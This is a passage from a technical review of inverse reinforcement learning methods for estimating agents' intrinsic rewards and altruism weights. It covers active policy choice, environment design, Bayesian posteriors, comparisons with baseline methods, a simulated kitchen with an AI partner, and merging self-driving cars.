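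They prove that data from one fixed pair of policies can be useless for this purpose, no matter how much there is. Their proof can be adapted to the kitchen example. Suppose the observer's robot stands at the pot half the time. One chef likes the robot's company, so going to the pot is worth 0.5 more to him than going to the fridge when the robot is at the pot, and 0.5 less when it isn't. Another chef avoids the robot and has the opposite preferences. The average difference is zero for both chefs, so both go to the pot half the time as long as the robot keeps this policy. If the robot always stays at the pot, then at β = 1 the first chef goes there 62% of the time and the second 38%, so an observer who wants the chef at the pot needs to know which of the two she is dealing with.

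These two chefs would behave differently if the robot stood at the pot 60% of the time, but another pair of chefs would then be indistinguishable. The observer can't rule out in advance that a fixed policy will hide the differences that matter, though it doesn't always do so.

Changing the policy removes this obstacle, but learning still takes time. Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d features. They construct a game in which every method, however cleverly it chooses its policies, has a worst-case expected loss after K rounds of at least

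$$\frac{1}{44}\,R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the leader's largest possible reward. The result holds when d is at least 32 and K is large enough. In this game, only one of the leader's d actions affects the follower's preferences, and only slightly, so the leader has to spread her rounds over many actions to find it. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

Their algorithm has five steps:

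1. Before the game starts, calculate a mix of leader actions that would reveal something about every feature the follower's choices can reveal, and play it for a warm-up period.
2. Estimate the follower's weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed responses most probable.
3. For each policy the leader could play next, use this estimate to predict how much the response would reveal about each weight. Play the policy that reveals most about the weights that earlier rounds have left most uncertain.
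4. Observe the follower's action and estimate the weights again from all the data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for K rounds, then choose the leader's best policy under the final estimate.

Step 3 uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the follower's actions change with the weights. G is the information collected so far, and $I_\mu$ is the information policy μ would add. The algorithm chooses the policy that maximises the trace of $G^{-1}I_\mu$. The inverse gives more importance to what the observer knows least about.

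After a long enough warm-up, the leader's loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt{K}$ with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. Bergerault and colleagues also claim that the average loss is of order $\sqrt{d/K}$, which would match the lower bound. They say this follows by a standard argument, but averaging the high-probability bound seems to give only $d/\sqrt{K}$. The algorithm therefore has the best possible dependence on the number of rounds, but it is less certain that the same is true for the number of features.

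The theory requires a warm-up that grows exponentially with the follower's choice precision, because a follower who almost never makes a mistake reveals little about the options he rejects.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from records of elephant movements. The simulation represents the park as a five-by-five grid with 23 accessible locations. Rangers choose probabilities for 23 patrol schedules, and a poacher responds by choosing a location. The more rangers patrol a location, the less he values it, down to a third of its normal value under full coverage. The algorithm had to learn the weights on three features: patrol coverage, the location's value and the product of the two.

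The researchers ran the simulation 50 times, with up to 1,600 poacher actions per run. The active algorithm roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including choosing patrols at random and sampling from an equilibrium the players had already reached. When the rangers wanted the opposite of what the poacher wanted, the best method based on a fixed equilibrium did nearly as well. The active algorithm had a clearer advantage when the researchers reused the learned rewards for ten other ranger objectives. A warm-up of 50 rounds made little difference.

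This is good evidence that varied patrols produce a more reusable estimate, though the simulated poachers followed the same logit rule the algorithm assumes.

None of this work estimates altruism. The algorithm learns the follower's reward but doesn't separate out how much of it comes from concern for the leader. An observer who knows the money payoffs could adapt it by using the follower's own payoff and the leader's payoff as the two features. The ratio of their weights would then be λ. But the guarantee covers only the leader's loss, so her estimate of λ could be poor if the error made little difference to her best policy.

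### Changing the agent's surroundings

The kitchen also has states that change over time, which Bergerault and colleagues leave for future work. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies an observer who acts alongside a partner in such a setting. Both want the same thing, but only the partner knows what it is, much as only the human knows the reward that human and robot share in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). At the start of each episode, the observer commits to a policy that the partner can see. Her policy shapes the environment in which the partner acts, much as a colleague who blocks the pot shapes the chef's.

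If the partner responds optimally and the observer has complete control over how the partner's actions change the state, the partner's response to a single well-chosen policy reveals the reward up to scale and an added constant. The right policy depends on the reward the observer is trying to learn, so she can't play it at the start, but she can use it to check a guess in one episode.

In one experiment by Kleine Büning and colleagues, an observer and her partner move a cart around a seven-by-seven grid to collect three hidden rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3. At each step, the observer unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the partner, who knows where the rewards are, tries to move it through one. An observer who changed her policy between episodes learned much more than one who kept the same policy. Extra episodes under the same policy also helped, but the researchers conclude that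 observing the partner under new conditions is generally more useful than collecting more data under the same ones.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the observer a rule for choosing the next environment. She starts with a posterior over rewards and picks the environment T that solves

$$\max_T \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\bigr].$$

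Here $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the value of policy π under reward R, and $V^*_{R,T}$ is the value of the best policy for that reward. For each environment, she finds the policy that does best on average over the rewards she still considers plausible, then calculates how much worse it does than an agent who knows the true reward. She picks the environment where this gap is largest, watches the agent there once, updates her posterior and repeats.

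In their maze example, the agent walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding squares of lava. If the maze stays fixed, the observer sees the agent visit the same goal every time and never learns about the other two. By changing the maze over three rounds, she finds all three goals and most of the lava.

The rule avoids wasting observations on rewards that could never affect what anyone should do, but this can be a drawback when studying motives. Suppose every available kitchen contains a colleague who wants tomatoes. A chef who cares about the colleague and a chef who likes passing tomatoes might then have the same best policy everywhere. The gap would be zero, so by this rule there would be nothing left to learn. An observer interested in λ should instead choose the situations that would most narrow her posterior over λ.

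### What to vary

When the payoffs are known, the log-odds of helping are β(w − c + λb), so varying the colleague's gain b and the cost c lets the observer separate λ from w, the chef's liking for the act. The observer should also include cases where the chef can't affect her colleague, such as when he has gone home and b = 0. If she knows he has left and is still willing to pass tomatoes, that remaining willingness isn't concern for him.

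How far to vary them depends on the chef. Suppose β = 1, w = 1 and λ = 0.5. The observer knows β but not w or λ, and records 100 choices in each of two situations.

| Colleague's gain in the two situations | Cost to the chef | How often she helps | Standard error of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 73% and 88% | 0.19 |
| 0 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 50% and 88% | 0.09 |
| 0 and 8 | 1 and 1 | 50% and 98% | 0.10 |
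| 0 and 8 | 1 and 5 | 50% and 50% | 0.04 |

Replacing the colleague who gains 2 with one who gains nothing halves the error. Raising the larger gain from 4 to 8 doesn't reduce the error by itself, because the chef then helps almost every time and the observer learns little from each choice. If she also has to give up more to help, she becomes undecided again, and the error falls by more than half.

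These undecided points also let the observer work out w and λ without knowing the chef's choice precision. If she helps half the time in both situations of the last row, then w − 1 = 0 and w − 5 + 8λ = 0, so w = 1 and λ = 0.5. This fails if she chooses at random, which the observer can detect by adding a choice with an obvious answer.

The observer can't find the undecided points without some idea of w and λ, so she has to adjust the situations as she learns, as Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm does. They tested it in a game where only one leader action affected the follower's reward. It learned quickly, while methods that chose policies at random did poorly, and the gap grew as they added more useless actions. A kitchen may well be similar, since in most of its states nothing the chef does can help anyone.

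In a working kitchen, the observer has to infer b, so it helps to record each colleague when his choices show what he wants for himself, such as when he chooses between a tomato and an onion and nobody else needs either.

### More groups or longer recordings

Recording a new group leaves less time to record the existing ones. The results of Kleine Büning et al. favour new groups, but their observer knew her own policy exactly. An observer who only watches has to estimate each colleague's policy and intrinsic rewards from the same recordings, and a few minutes with each pair may not be enough.

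Who is in each group therefore matters, as well as how many groups there are. She could get ten pairs by pairing one chef with ten new colleagues, or by using every pairing of five chefs. With the five chefs, she has five people's intrinsic rewards to estimate instead of eleven, and she sees each person with four partners, whereas she would see each new colleague with only one. Rotating the same chefs is usually the better use of her time, unless they all want the same things.

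The case for more partners is stronger if the chef's altruism varies between them. Suppose her λ has a standard deviation of 0.3 across possible partners, and the observer wants to estimate the average. The observer has time for 400 recordings, which would give a standard error of 0.1 if λ didn't vary. Dividing them equally gives a standard error of about 0.23 with two partners, 0.14 with ten, and 0.11 with forty. With only two partners, even unlimited recordings can't bring it below 0.21. This assumes each recording is equally informative whoever the partner is, which becomes less plausible as the recordings of each partner get shorter.

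A reasonable plan is to record every available pairing of agents briefly, find the pairings where the explanations that still fit the data predict different behaviour, and spend the rest of the time recording those.

### If the agent notices

The chef may realise that somebody is testing her. These methods need her to notice and respond to her partner's new policy, but they assume that she responds only to the present situation and doesn't try to influence what the observer concludes. Bergerault and colleagues' follower treats every round as if it were the last. A real poacher who knew that rangers were learning from his choices might avoid his favourite location for a few weeks so that they would stop patrolling it.

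A partner with shared goals may also act for the observer's benefit. A chef who wants the robot to learn where the tomatoes go might carry one there slowly and conspicuously. If the robot interprets this as ordinary behaviour, it may conclude that she enjoys carrying tomatoes.

A fixed pleasure in looking generous is part of w and doesn't bias the estimate of λ. But helping someone who gains more probably looks more generous. If the chef has λ = 0 but looking generous is worth 0.5b to her, she will behave exactly as if λ were 0.5. Changing colleagues or costs won't reveal the mistake, because this pleasure varies with b just as altruism would.

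Probing can also change the concern it is meant to measure. If a robot blocks the chef's pot to see how she reacts, it treats her badly, and in Charness and Rabin's model she then gives less weight to its payoff.

The observer can reduce these problems by relying on changes that would happen anyway, such as holidays and shift rotations. She can also repeat an early test later. If the chef has become more generous in the same situation, something other than a fixed λ is affecting her choices. If the observer can credibly promise that the results won't affect how anyone treats the chef, the chef has less reason to pretend. But a poacher is unlikely to believe such a promise from the rangers.

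## Estimating both quantities from recorded interactions

After recording several groups, the observer has to find the intrinsic rewards and altruism weights that explain their behaviour. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen, with 3,420 states, five actions and three chefs, she has to estimate 51,300 intrinsic rewards and three altruism weights. Villin and Dimitrakakis offer two Bayesian methods. In the direct method, the Direct Reward Posterior, the observer works out how the chefs would behave under each candidate set of rewards and compares this with the recordings. In the policy-first method, the Policy-Oriented Reward Posterior, she first estimates how the chefs behave, then looks for rewards that would make this behaviour sensible.

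### The direct method

A candidate is a guess at every agent's intrinsic reward and λ. To score one, the observer takes four steps:

1. Combine the guesses into an effective reward for each agent in each group.
2. Compute the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of each group under those rewards.
3. Find the probability that the equilibrium policies give to each recorded action, and multiply these probabilities together.
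4. Multiply the result by the candidate's prior probability.

Each chef has the same intrinsic reward and the same λ in all her groups, so a candidate that explains how she treats one colleague but not another gets a low score. The observer doesn't know the choice precision β either, so she averages over its prior:

$$P(\mathcal R\mid \mathcal X)\;\propto\; P(\mathcal R)\prod_{g}\;\prod_{(s,\mathbf a)\in \mathcal D_g}\int \pi^*_{R_g}(\mathbf a\mid s;\beta)\,dP(\beta).$$

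Here $\mathcal R$ is the candidate, $\mathcal X$ is the full set of recordings, $\mathcal D_g$ is the part from group g, and π* is the equilibrium policy.

The average over β is inside the product, as if each chef's carefulness were drawn anew at every step. The observer therefore can't learn from the recordings that a chef is consistently careful. If β stays fixed, as it did in Villin and Dimitrakakis's simulations, she would do better to take the product first and then average over β.

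Computing the equilibria makes the method slow, because the computer has to solve for all the policies in a group together and start again for every candidate.

### The policy-first method

The policy-first method avoids computing equilibria:

1. For each group, sample many sets of policies that could have produced the recording. A policy is more probable if it gives the recorded actions a higher probability. Rewards play no part in this step.
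2. Take a candidate and measure how far each sampled set of policies is from optimal under it. This distance is the gap, Δ.
3. For each group, average $e^{-c\Delta}$ over the sampled policies and over β. Multiply these averages together and by the candidate's prior probability.

The constant c sets how firmly the observer believes that the agents are close to optimal.

Villin and Dimitrakakis define two gaps. The QRE Imitation Gap (QIG) is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs:

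$$\Delta^{\text{QIG}} = \max_i\,\max_{\pi_i'}\,\sum_s \Bigl[V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s)\Bigr].$$

The values V include the small bonus for random choice that makes the logit rule optimal. To compute this gap, the observer has to find each agent's best response to the others, which is easier than finding an equilibrium but still slow in large groups.

The Policy Stability Gap (PSG) is cheaper. The observer works out what each action is worth to an agent if everybody carries on with the sampled policies, applies the logit rule to those values, and compares the result, σ, with the agent's sampled policy:

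$$\Delta^{\text{PSG}} = \max_i \sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_i(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot|s;\beta)\bigr).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The observer only has to evaluate policies she already has. She doesn't need to decide which of several equilibria the chefs are playing, because the sampled policies come from the recordings.

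For a single decision, the QIG is the PSG divided by β. In longer games, the QIG also includes what an agent could gain by changing its later actions.

In the tomato example, the chef loses 0.2 by passing the tomato and her colleague gains 1. Suppose she passes it 70% of the time, β = 1 and c = 10. The four explanations start out equally likely.

| Explanation | Logit rule predicts passing | PSG | Posterior |
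|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to harm him (λ = −1) | 23% | 0.492 | 0.3% |
| Indifferent to him (λ = 0) | 45% | 0.127 | 12% |
| Cares equally (λ = 1) | 69% | 0.0002 | 44% |
| Indifferent, likes passing (λ = 0) | 69% | 0.0002 | 44% |

The new method still gives equal scores to the chef who cares and the chef who likes passing, so it needs several groups as much as the old one does.

The choice of c affects how confident the observer becomes. The posteriors in the table are the same as the direct method would give if the chef had passed the tomato seven times out of ten. If she had passed it 700 times out of 1,000, the direct method would almost rule out plain indifference, whereas the policy-first method with c = 10 would still give it 12%. More recordings make the observer surer of the policies, but c determines how strongly those policies count as evidence about the rewards. The width of the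 posterior over λ therefore depends partly on the observer's choice of c, and the observer shouldn't read it as an ordinary margin of error.

The method also relies on an approximation. Strictly, the observer should rescale the weights $e^{-c\Delta}$ separately for each sampled policy so that they sum to one over all candidates, but Villin and Dimitrakakis use the same scale for every policy. In their tests on 200 sampled policies, the correct scale typically varied by no more than 20%, though they only tried candidates close to the true rewards. Their theoretical argument for the QIG is weaker because it assumes that only one reward makes a given policy optimal, which contradicts their Proposition 1.

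### How much rationality the method assumes

Villin and Dimitrakakis's conclusion that the policy-first method works "without restrictive assumptions on agent rationality" is too strong. The observer makes no assumption about rationality when she samples policies, but she then scores each candidate by how close to optimal those policies would be if that candidate were correct. The PSG is zero exactly when the agents play a QRE, so the best-scoring candidates are those under which the chefs come closest to the equilibrium that the direct method assumes.

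An earlier version of the work, *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025), more accurately describes the assumption as near-optimality. In the later version, Villin and Dimitrakakis admit that their gaps may not capture human irrationality. Occasional mistakes should have little effect on either method's estimates, but a chef who consistently misjudges what her colleague wants could make both inaccurate.

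### Priors and sampling

The observer needs four priors, including one for λ and one for policies. Villin and Dimitrakakis use a flat prior from −5 to 5 for λ and a Gaussian prior centred on equal probabilities for all actions for policies. With this policy prior, a chef appears indifferent in any state that the recordings don't cover, which can mislead the observer if she stays out of a corner of the kitchen because she hates it.

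They use a Gaussian prior centred on zero for intrinsic rewards, intending states with little data to carry no reward. In their appendix, however, the Gaussian applies to a parameter that a sigmoid then converts to a reward between 0 and 1, so a parameter of zero gives a reward of 0.5. In a kitchen where most actions are worth 0, a state that nobody visited would then look attractive.

The prior on β is exponential. The simulated agents have a β of 0.1 in the main random games and 0.05 in the kitchen. β is almost certainly the inverse of choice precision here, as in the earlier version, where a larger β makes behaviour more random. If so, the agents' choice precisions were 10 and 20, rather than the very low 0.1 and 0.05. The prior's printed setting implies an average of 0.1, the true value in the random games, so the observer starts with a very good idea of β even though she isn't told it.

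No computer can score every candidate, so Villin and Dimitrakakis use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which concentrates on the plausible ones. Write ψ for the list of all reward and altruism parameters. At each step the sampler moves ψ uphill on the log of the posterior and adds random noise:

$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\,\nabla \log P(\psi_t\mid\mathcal X) + \eta_t,\qquad \eta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\epsilon_t).$$

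Without the noise, ψ would climb towards a peak and stop. With it, ψ keeps wandering and, in theory, visits candidates roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. The observer throws away the early steps and keeps the rest as her sample. (Anyone copying the printed algorithm for the policy-first method should change a sign, because it adds the gradient of the gap where it should subtract it.)

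Villin and Dimitrakakis don't prove that the sampler converges in their setting. Even with a Gaussian prior on rewards, the posterior can have several peaks because λ multiplies the colleagues' rewards, although they argue that it has only one. A sampler that stays near one peak can give a narrow range for λ and miss an equally good explanation. The observer can check for this by running the sampler from several starting points.

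### The two baselines

Villin and Dimitrakakis compare their methods with two others designed to infer a single reward for each agent, without separating intrinsic reward from concern for others.

The older one, MA-AIRL, comes from Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each agent, a program called a discriminator learns to tell recorded actions from the actions of a policy in training, while the policy learns to fool it. The discriminator's estimate that an action came from the recordings has the form

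$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + q(a|s)},$$

where q is the probability that the policy in training gives to the action. Once the policy imitates the agent well, f indicates how good each action is for the agent. Yu and colleagues then split f into an estimated reward and a potential-shaping term, so that the shaping term can absorb the part of f that comes from later rewards.

They also assume a different equilibrium. Agents take turns redrawing their actions by the logit rule, each responding to the others' latest actions, until the probabilities of their joint actions stop changing. The earlier handover example had three QREs at β = 4, but this process has only one equilibrium, in which the chefs choose the same counter 98% of the time and use each counter equally often.

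Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on a game in which one agent tries to reach a target while an adversary tries to keep it away. The average correlation between estimated and true rewards was 0.694, compared with 0.445 for an earlier imitation method. This is useful for reproducing behaviour, but estimating λ also requires the units of reward, which a correlation does not measure.

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid the contest between discriminator and policy. Their method, MAMQL, learns the value of each of an agent's actions, averaged over what the others are likely to do. Applying the logit rule to these values, $\bar Q$, gives the agent's policy. The reward then follows by subtraction:

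$$\bar R(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')].$$

The part of an action's value that doesn't come from the next state must come from the immediate reward. Training favours values that imply high rewards for the recorded actions, and a penalty stops these rewards from growing without limit.

Haynam and colleagues report that MAMQL often beat earlier methods by a factor of two to five or more in average reward, data efficiency and reward recovery. In one of their tests, set in a kitchen, both chefs received a reward of 10 whenever either delivered a soup. The chefs' interests never conflicted, so the method didn't have to distinguish self-interest from altruism in that test.

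Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted both baselines by making each agent's reward its intrinsic reward plus λ times the other agents' average intrinsic reward. They also gave the baselines the true β. They didn't extend the baselines to several groups, so each one learned from recordings of a single group, but the total number of recordings was the same for every method.

### Random games

The main experiment used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The players were drawn from four agents, which made four groups possible. Villin and Dimitrakakis drew each agent's λ uniformly from −5 to 5 and gave it an intrinsic reward of 1 for randomly selected state-action pairs and 0 for all others. They supplied 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or 50 from each of the four. The table gives the average error in λ over ten runs, on a scale where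 1 is the expected error of random guessing.

| Method | Error in λ, four groups | Error in λ, one group | Running time, four groups | Running time, one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-first with PSG | 0.024 | 0.352 | 6 min | 5 min |
| Policy-first with QIG | 0.392 | 1.431 | 11 min | 5 min |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 | 103 min | 15 min |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 | – | 5 min |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 | – | 49 min |

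These are squared errors, so they are hard to interpret directly. If random guessing means drawing λ uniformly from −5 to 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to missing the true λ by about 0.6, and 0.352 to missing it by about 2.4. An observer who ignored the recordings and always answered λ = 0 would score 0.5, which is better than MAMQL did. An observer who always picked the end of the range farther from the true λ would score 3.5, only slightly worse than MA-AIRL.

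The policy-first method with the PSG clearly improved when it used several groups. Its error in intrinsic rewards also fell, by a factor of about seven. The QIG did much worse, even though the two gaps are closely related for a single decision.

An error of 0.6 is small for a range of ten, but it would be large when estimating most people's altruism. The Zurich students' altruism weights mostly lay between −0.3 and 0.9, so an observer who was off by that much could easily confuse a strong altruist with a moderate one.

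Villin and Dimitrakakis also tried smaller games with four players, 16 states and a pool of six agents, which allows 15 groups. Separating λ from intrinsic rewards was very hard with all their methods when they used a single group, and much easier with five. Beyond that there was a trade-off, because adding groups left fewer recordings of each.

The direct method got worse in these games as the number of recordings grew. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that equilibria are harder to fit to larger datasets. More data should help a Bayesian method with the right model and a good sampler, so the decline probably comes from a fault in the sampling or in how the method averages over β.

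### Why one group was enough for the direct method

In the larger games, the direct method had an error of only 0.059 with one group, although a single group isn't supposed to be enough to determine λ. With four groups the error was 0.040, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The limits on rewards may explain part of this. In the earlier example of potential shaping, two chefs behaved identically, but one got a reward of −0.5 for putting a tomato back. An observer who knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1 can rule out that chef's reward function.

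For a selfish agent, such limits can remove the ambiguity entirely. Suppose that in every state one action is worth 0 and another 1. Shaping changes the reward for an action by $\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$.

- If the highest potential is above zero, this change is negative for every action in the state that has it. The action worth 0 would then fall below the lower limit.
- If the lowest potential is below zero, the change is positive for every action in the state that has it. The action worth 1 would then exceed the upper limit.

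So the potential has to be zero everywhere, and one environment is enough to determine the reward.

All the true rewards in the random games were 0 or 1, and Villin and Dimitrakakis restricted the methods' reward estimates to that range. These limits must have excluded many explanations that the theory allows. They also help to put all the agents' rewards on a common scale, which is necessary for determining λ. But they don't prove that one group was enough to determine λ, because some states may have had no action worth 1, and the argument above doesn't cover agents with an unknown λ.

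The limits can't be the whole explanation, because the policy-first method used the same limits and still had an error of 0.352 with one group. The direct method also had the advantages of a narrower prior on rewards and a greater weight on states that the agents visited often. The PSG weights every state equally, including those where the observer has seen too little to know the policy.

An observer of real chefs doesn't know the smallest and largest rewards they can feel. She would have to choose limits narrow enough to rule out many possibilities without ruling out the true one, so she shouldn't expect this result to let her estimate λ from a single pair.

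### The kitchen

In the kitchen, two of three chefs work each shift. The first gets an intrinsic reward of 1 for delivering soup, the second for cooking it, and the third for both. Villin and Dimitrakakis made all three mildly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0. The methods received 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one pair or split between the three possible pairs. The direct method and the QIG were too slow to include.

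The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner that acted on the estimated intrinsic rewards,

$$\hat R_1 = \hat r_1 + \lambda_{\text{AI}}\,\hat r_2,$$

and varied $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$ from −8 to 8. The remaining chef pursued her own true intrinsic reward and ignored the partner's. A good partner should behave like an ideal partner that knows the true rewards, and should benefit the chef to the same extent.

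| Method | Error in λ | Error in intrinsic rewards | Difference from ideal partner's policy | Error in chef's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-first with PSG, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Policy-first with PSG, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying the recorded behaviour | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With all three pairs, the policy-first partner behaved almost exactly like the ideal partner, even at levels of altruism that none of the recorded chefs had shown. Raising the MAMQL partner's altruism setting didn't help the chef, and sometimes she did worse.

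This can happen when the observer mistakes hostility for a preference. Suppose a chef wants to deliver soup but spends much of the recorded shift blocking the pot to annoy her colleague. An observer who concludes that she likes standing at the pot may build a partner that keeps the pot free for her. The higher the partner's altruism setting, the more of its own work it gives up to do this, and the less soup she has to deliver.

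The results for one pair allow a fairer comparison with MAMQL. The two methods made similar errors in λ. The policy-first method estimated intrinsic rewards better, and its partner benefited the chef more, but MAMQL's partner came closer to the ideal partner's policy. Most of the improvement in the kitchen therefore came from recording more pairs, and MAMQL might also improve if it were adapted to use them.

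Closeness to the ideal policy was also a poor guide to how much the chef benefited. Copying recorded behaviour gave the second-closest policy but the worst outcome for her. A partner can match the ideal policy in most situations and still fail in the few where help matters.

The kitchen experiment is weaker evidence that the method can measure altruism. If random guessing again means a uniform draw from −5 to 5, an error of 0.008 corresponds to missing λ by about 0.26, roughly the width of the entire range of the chefs' true weights (0.25). Always guessing λ = 0 would have scored about 0.0025, a lower error than any of the methods achieved. The partner's success depended on the estimated intrinsic rewards, not the estimated altruism, because the researchers chose the partner's altruism weight themselves.

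### Sensitivity to the settings

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested how much their results depend on β and the priors, using three-player games with 343 states. Both methods did poorly when the agents behaved almost randomly, which reveals little about what they want, and when they hardly ever made mistakes. The policy-first method with the PSG was stable for values of β between 0.05 and 0.5, which correspond to choice precisions between about 20 and 2.

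The prior on β had little effect, and even a flat one gave accurate estimates of intrinsic rewards. But both methods did badly when the prior on rewards was very narrow or very wide, and when it was almost flat, their estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. Estimates of λ were more sensitive to such settings than estimates of intrinsic rewards were.

A flat prior should have done little harm if the recordings had determined the rewards. Either there were too few recordings for the theory to be reliable, or the sampler couldn't find the right answer without an informative prior. Either way, an observer who reports λ should also report her prior over rewards.

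### Checking an estimate

Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated all their agents with QRE policies and gave the methods the exact rules of each game. An observer of real chefs also has to estimate how the kitchen works, and the chefs may not play anything close to a QRE. She can check her estimates in several ways before relying on them.

She can start by simulating her own kitchen, with the pairs and amount of footage she has. She chooses intrinsic rewards and altruism weights for the chefs, generates recordings, and checks whether her method recovers λ. She should include chefs with λ = 0, to see how often the method makes a selfish chef look altruistic. She should also give some chefs intrinsic rewards well inside the limits, such as 0.3 and 0.7, because Villin and Dimitrakakis only tried rewards at the limits. If she wants to report a 95% interval for λ, she can count how often it contains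 the true value and adjust c until it does about 95% of the time. Simulating chefs who don't follow the logit rule would test the method more severely than any published experiment has.

With real recordings, the observer can instead estimate rewards from two of the three pairs and predict how the third will behave. In the earlier example, a chef might pass tomatoes because she cares about her colleagues or because she likes passing them. She would pass a tomato to a colleague who has no use for it 50% of the time under the first explanation and 61% under the second. With 100 opportunities, this difference is about twice the sampling error. The observer should also compare the prediction from the estimated rewards with a simpler one, such as that the chef will do whatever she did with her previous partner. If the simpler prediction is just as good, the estimates of intrinsic reward and λ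 haven't improved the prediction.

She should also repeat the analysis with different priors and different limits on rewards. If λ moves from 0.5 to 0.1 when she makes the reward prior somewhat wider, the recordings aren't enough to tell whether the chef is altruistic. Varying c is also worthwhile, since it affects how much weight the policies carry relative to the prior.

Finally, the observer can copy the kitchen experiment by building a partner from her estimates, raising its λ and seeing whether the chef benefits. Her estimate of the chef's intrinsic reward is not a valid measure of that benefit, because a partner designed to increase the estimated reward should do so even if the estimate is wrong. Villin and Dimitrakakis could use the true rewards because they had chosen them. With a real chef, the observer needs separate evidence, such as whether the chef asks to work with the partner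 again.

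## Estimating concern for others while interacting

When a self-driving car merges from a slip road, its software has a few seconds to estimate whether the driver in the next lane will let it in. The software has to judge the driver's concern for others from a few movements of the driver's car, act on that judgement and revise it as the driver responds. It can't collect 1,000 recordings or observe how the driver treats a series of different partners.

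### What a yield reveals

Suppose selfish drivers yield 20% of the time and prosocial drivers 70%, and the observer initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely. If the driver yields once, the probability that he is prosocial rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 78%. If he yields twice, it rises to 92%. If he instead refuses at the first opportunity, it falls to 27%.

His next action is less certain. After one yield, the probability that he will yield again is 0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.2, or 59%. Even if the observer knew that he was prosocial, it would be only 70%, which is far too low to justify steering into his path. The car should therefore start to move over slowly, while it can still pull back, and check whether he makes room.

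The 20% figure may hold only for selfish drivers in a hurry. Suppose selfish drivers with time to spare yield 70% of the time, because a short delay hardly matters to them. Yielding is then no evidence of concern for others when the driver is in no hurry. If half of selfish drivers are in no hurry and the observer can't tell which, one yield raises the probability that a driver is prosocial to only 61%, two raise it to 65%, and no number of yields can raise it above two thirds.

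The observer also has to estimate how much a driver wants to save time, since that is part of his intrinsic reward. His driving on an empty road gives some evidence. If he was speeding a minute ago with nobody near him and now slows to make room for another car, he is probably giving up time he values.

Both kinds of driver yield 70% of the time at this merge, so the observer may not need to know which explanation is right here, though the difference will matter when the selfish driver is late for work. Because an observer can predict a driver's movements well while being wrong about his motive, accurate predictions are weak evidence for an estimate of altruism.

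The observer's own driving affects what it can learn about the other driver. Merging assertively usually gets it a gap but reveals almost nothing, because almost anyone will brake to avoid a crash once the observer's car is halfway across the line. If 98% of selfish drivers and 99% of prosocial drivers brake in that situation, seeing the other driver yield raises the probability that they are prosocial from 50% to only 50.3%.

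### Estimating SVO on the road

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, developed a method for estimating another driver's SVO, the angle form of the altruism weight, during an interaction. They first used IRL on recordings of human drivers to learn the rewards that drivers pursue for themselves. On the road, the car takes these rewards as given and estimates only the angle:

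1. For each candidate angle, compute a Nash equilibrium between the cars, which predicts the path the other driver will take.
2. Compare the predicted paths with his actual path. The closer the match, the more likely the angle.
3. Use the most likely angle to predict his next movements, and plan the car's own.
4. Repeat as he moves.

Computing an equilibrium normally means repeatedly updating each car's plan in response to the other's. Schwarting and colleagues turn this into a single optimisation problem that can be solved fast enough to use while driving. The safety constraints apply whatever the estimated angle is.

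They tested the predictions on 92 merges from NGSIM, a set of recordings of American motorway traffic. The table gives the squared error in predicted position, relative to a baseline in which each car treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Prediction method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Other cars as obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best constant SVO for each interaction | 0.821 |
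| Game with SVO re-estimated throughout | 0.753 |

Allowing for SVO therefore improved the predictions much more than the game alone did. It is less clear that the angle measures concern for others. In one merge, the driver already in the lane looked selfish after two seconds, more prosocial after five as he dropped back, and selfish again once he had closed the gap. His attitude to strangers probably didn't change twice in that time. He may not have noticed the merging car at first. An angle that can change from moment to moment can make up for anything the fixed rewards leave out, which may be why it predicts better than a constant one.

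Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, and the difference was statistically significant. But a merging driver has limited road left, and if the learned rewards understate how urgently he needs to merge, he will seem more competitive than he is.

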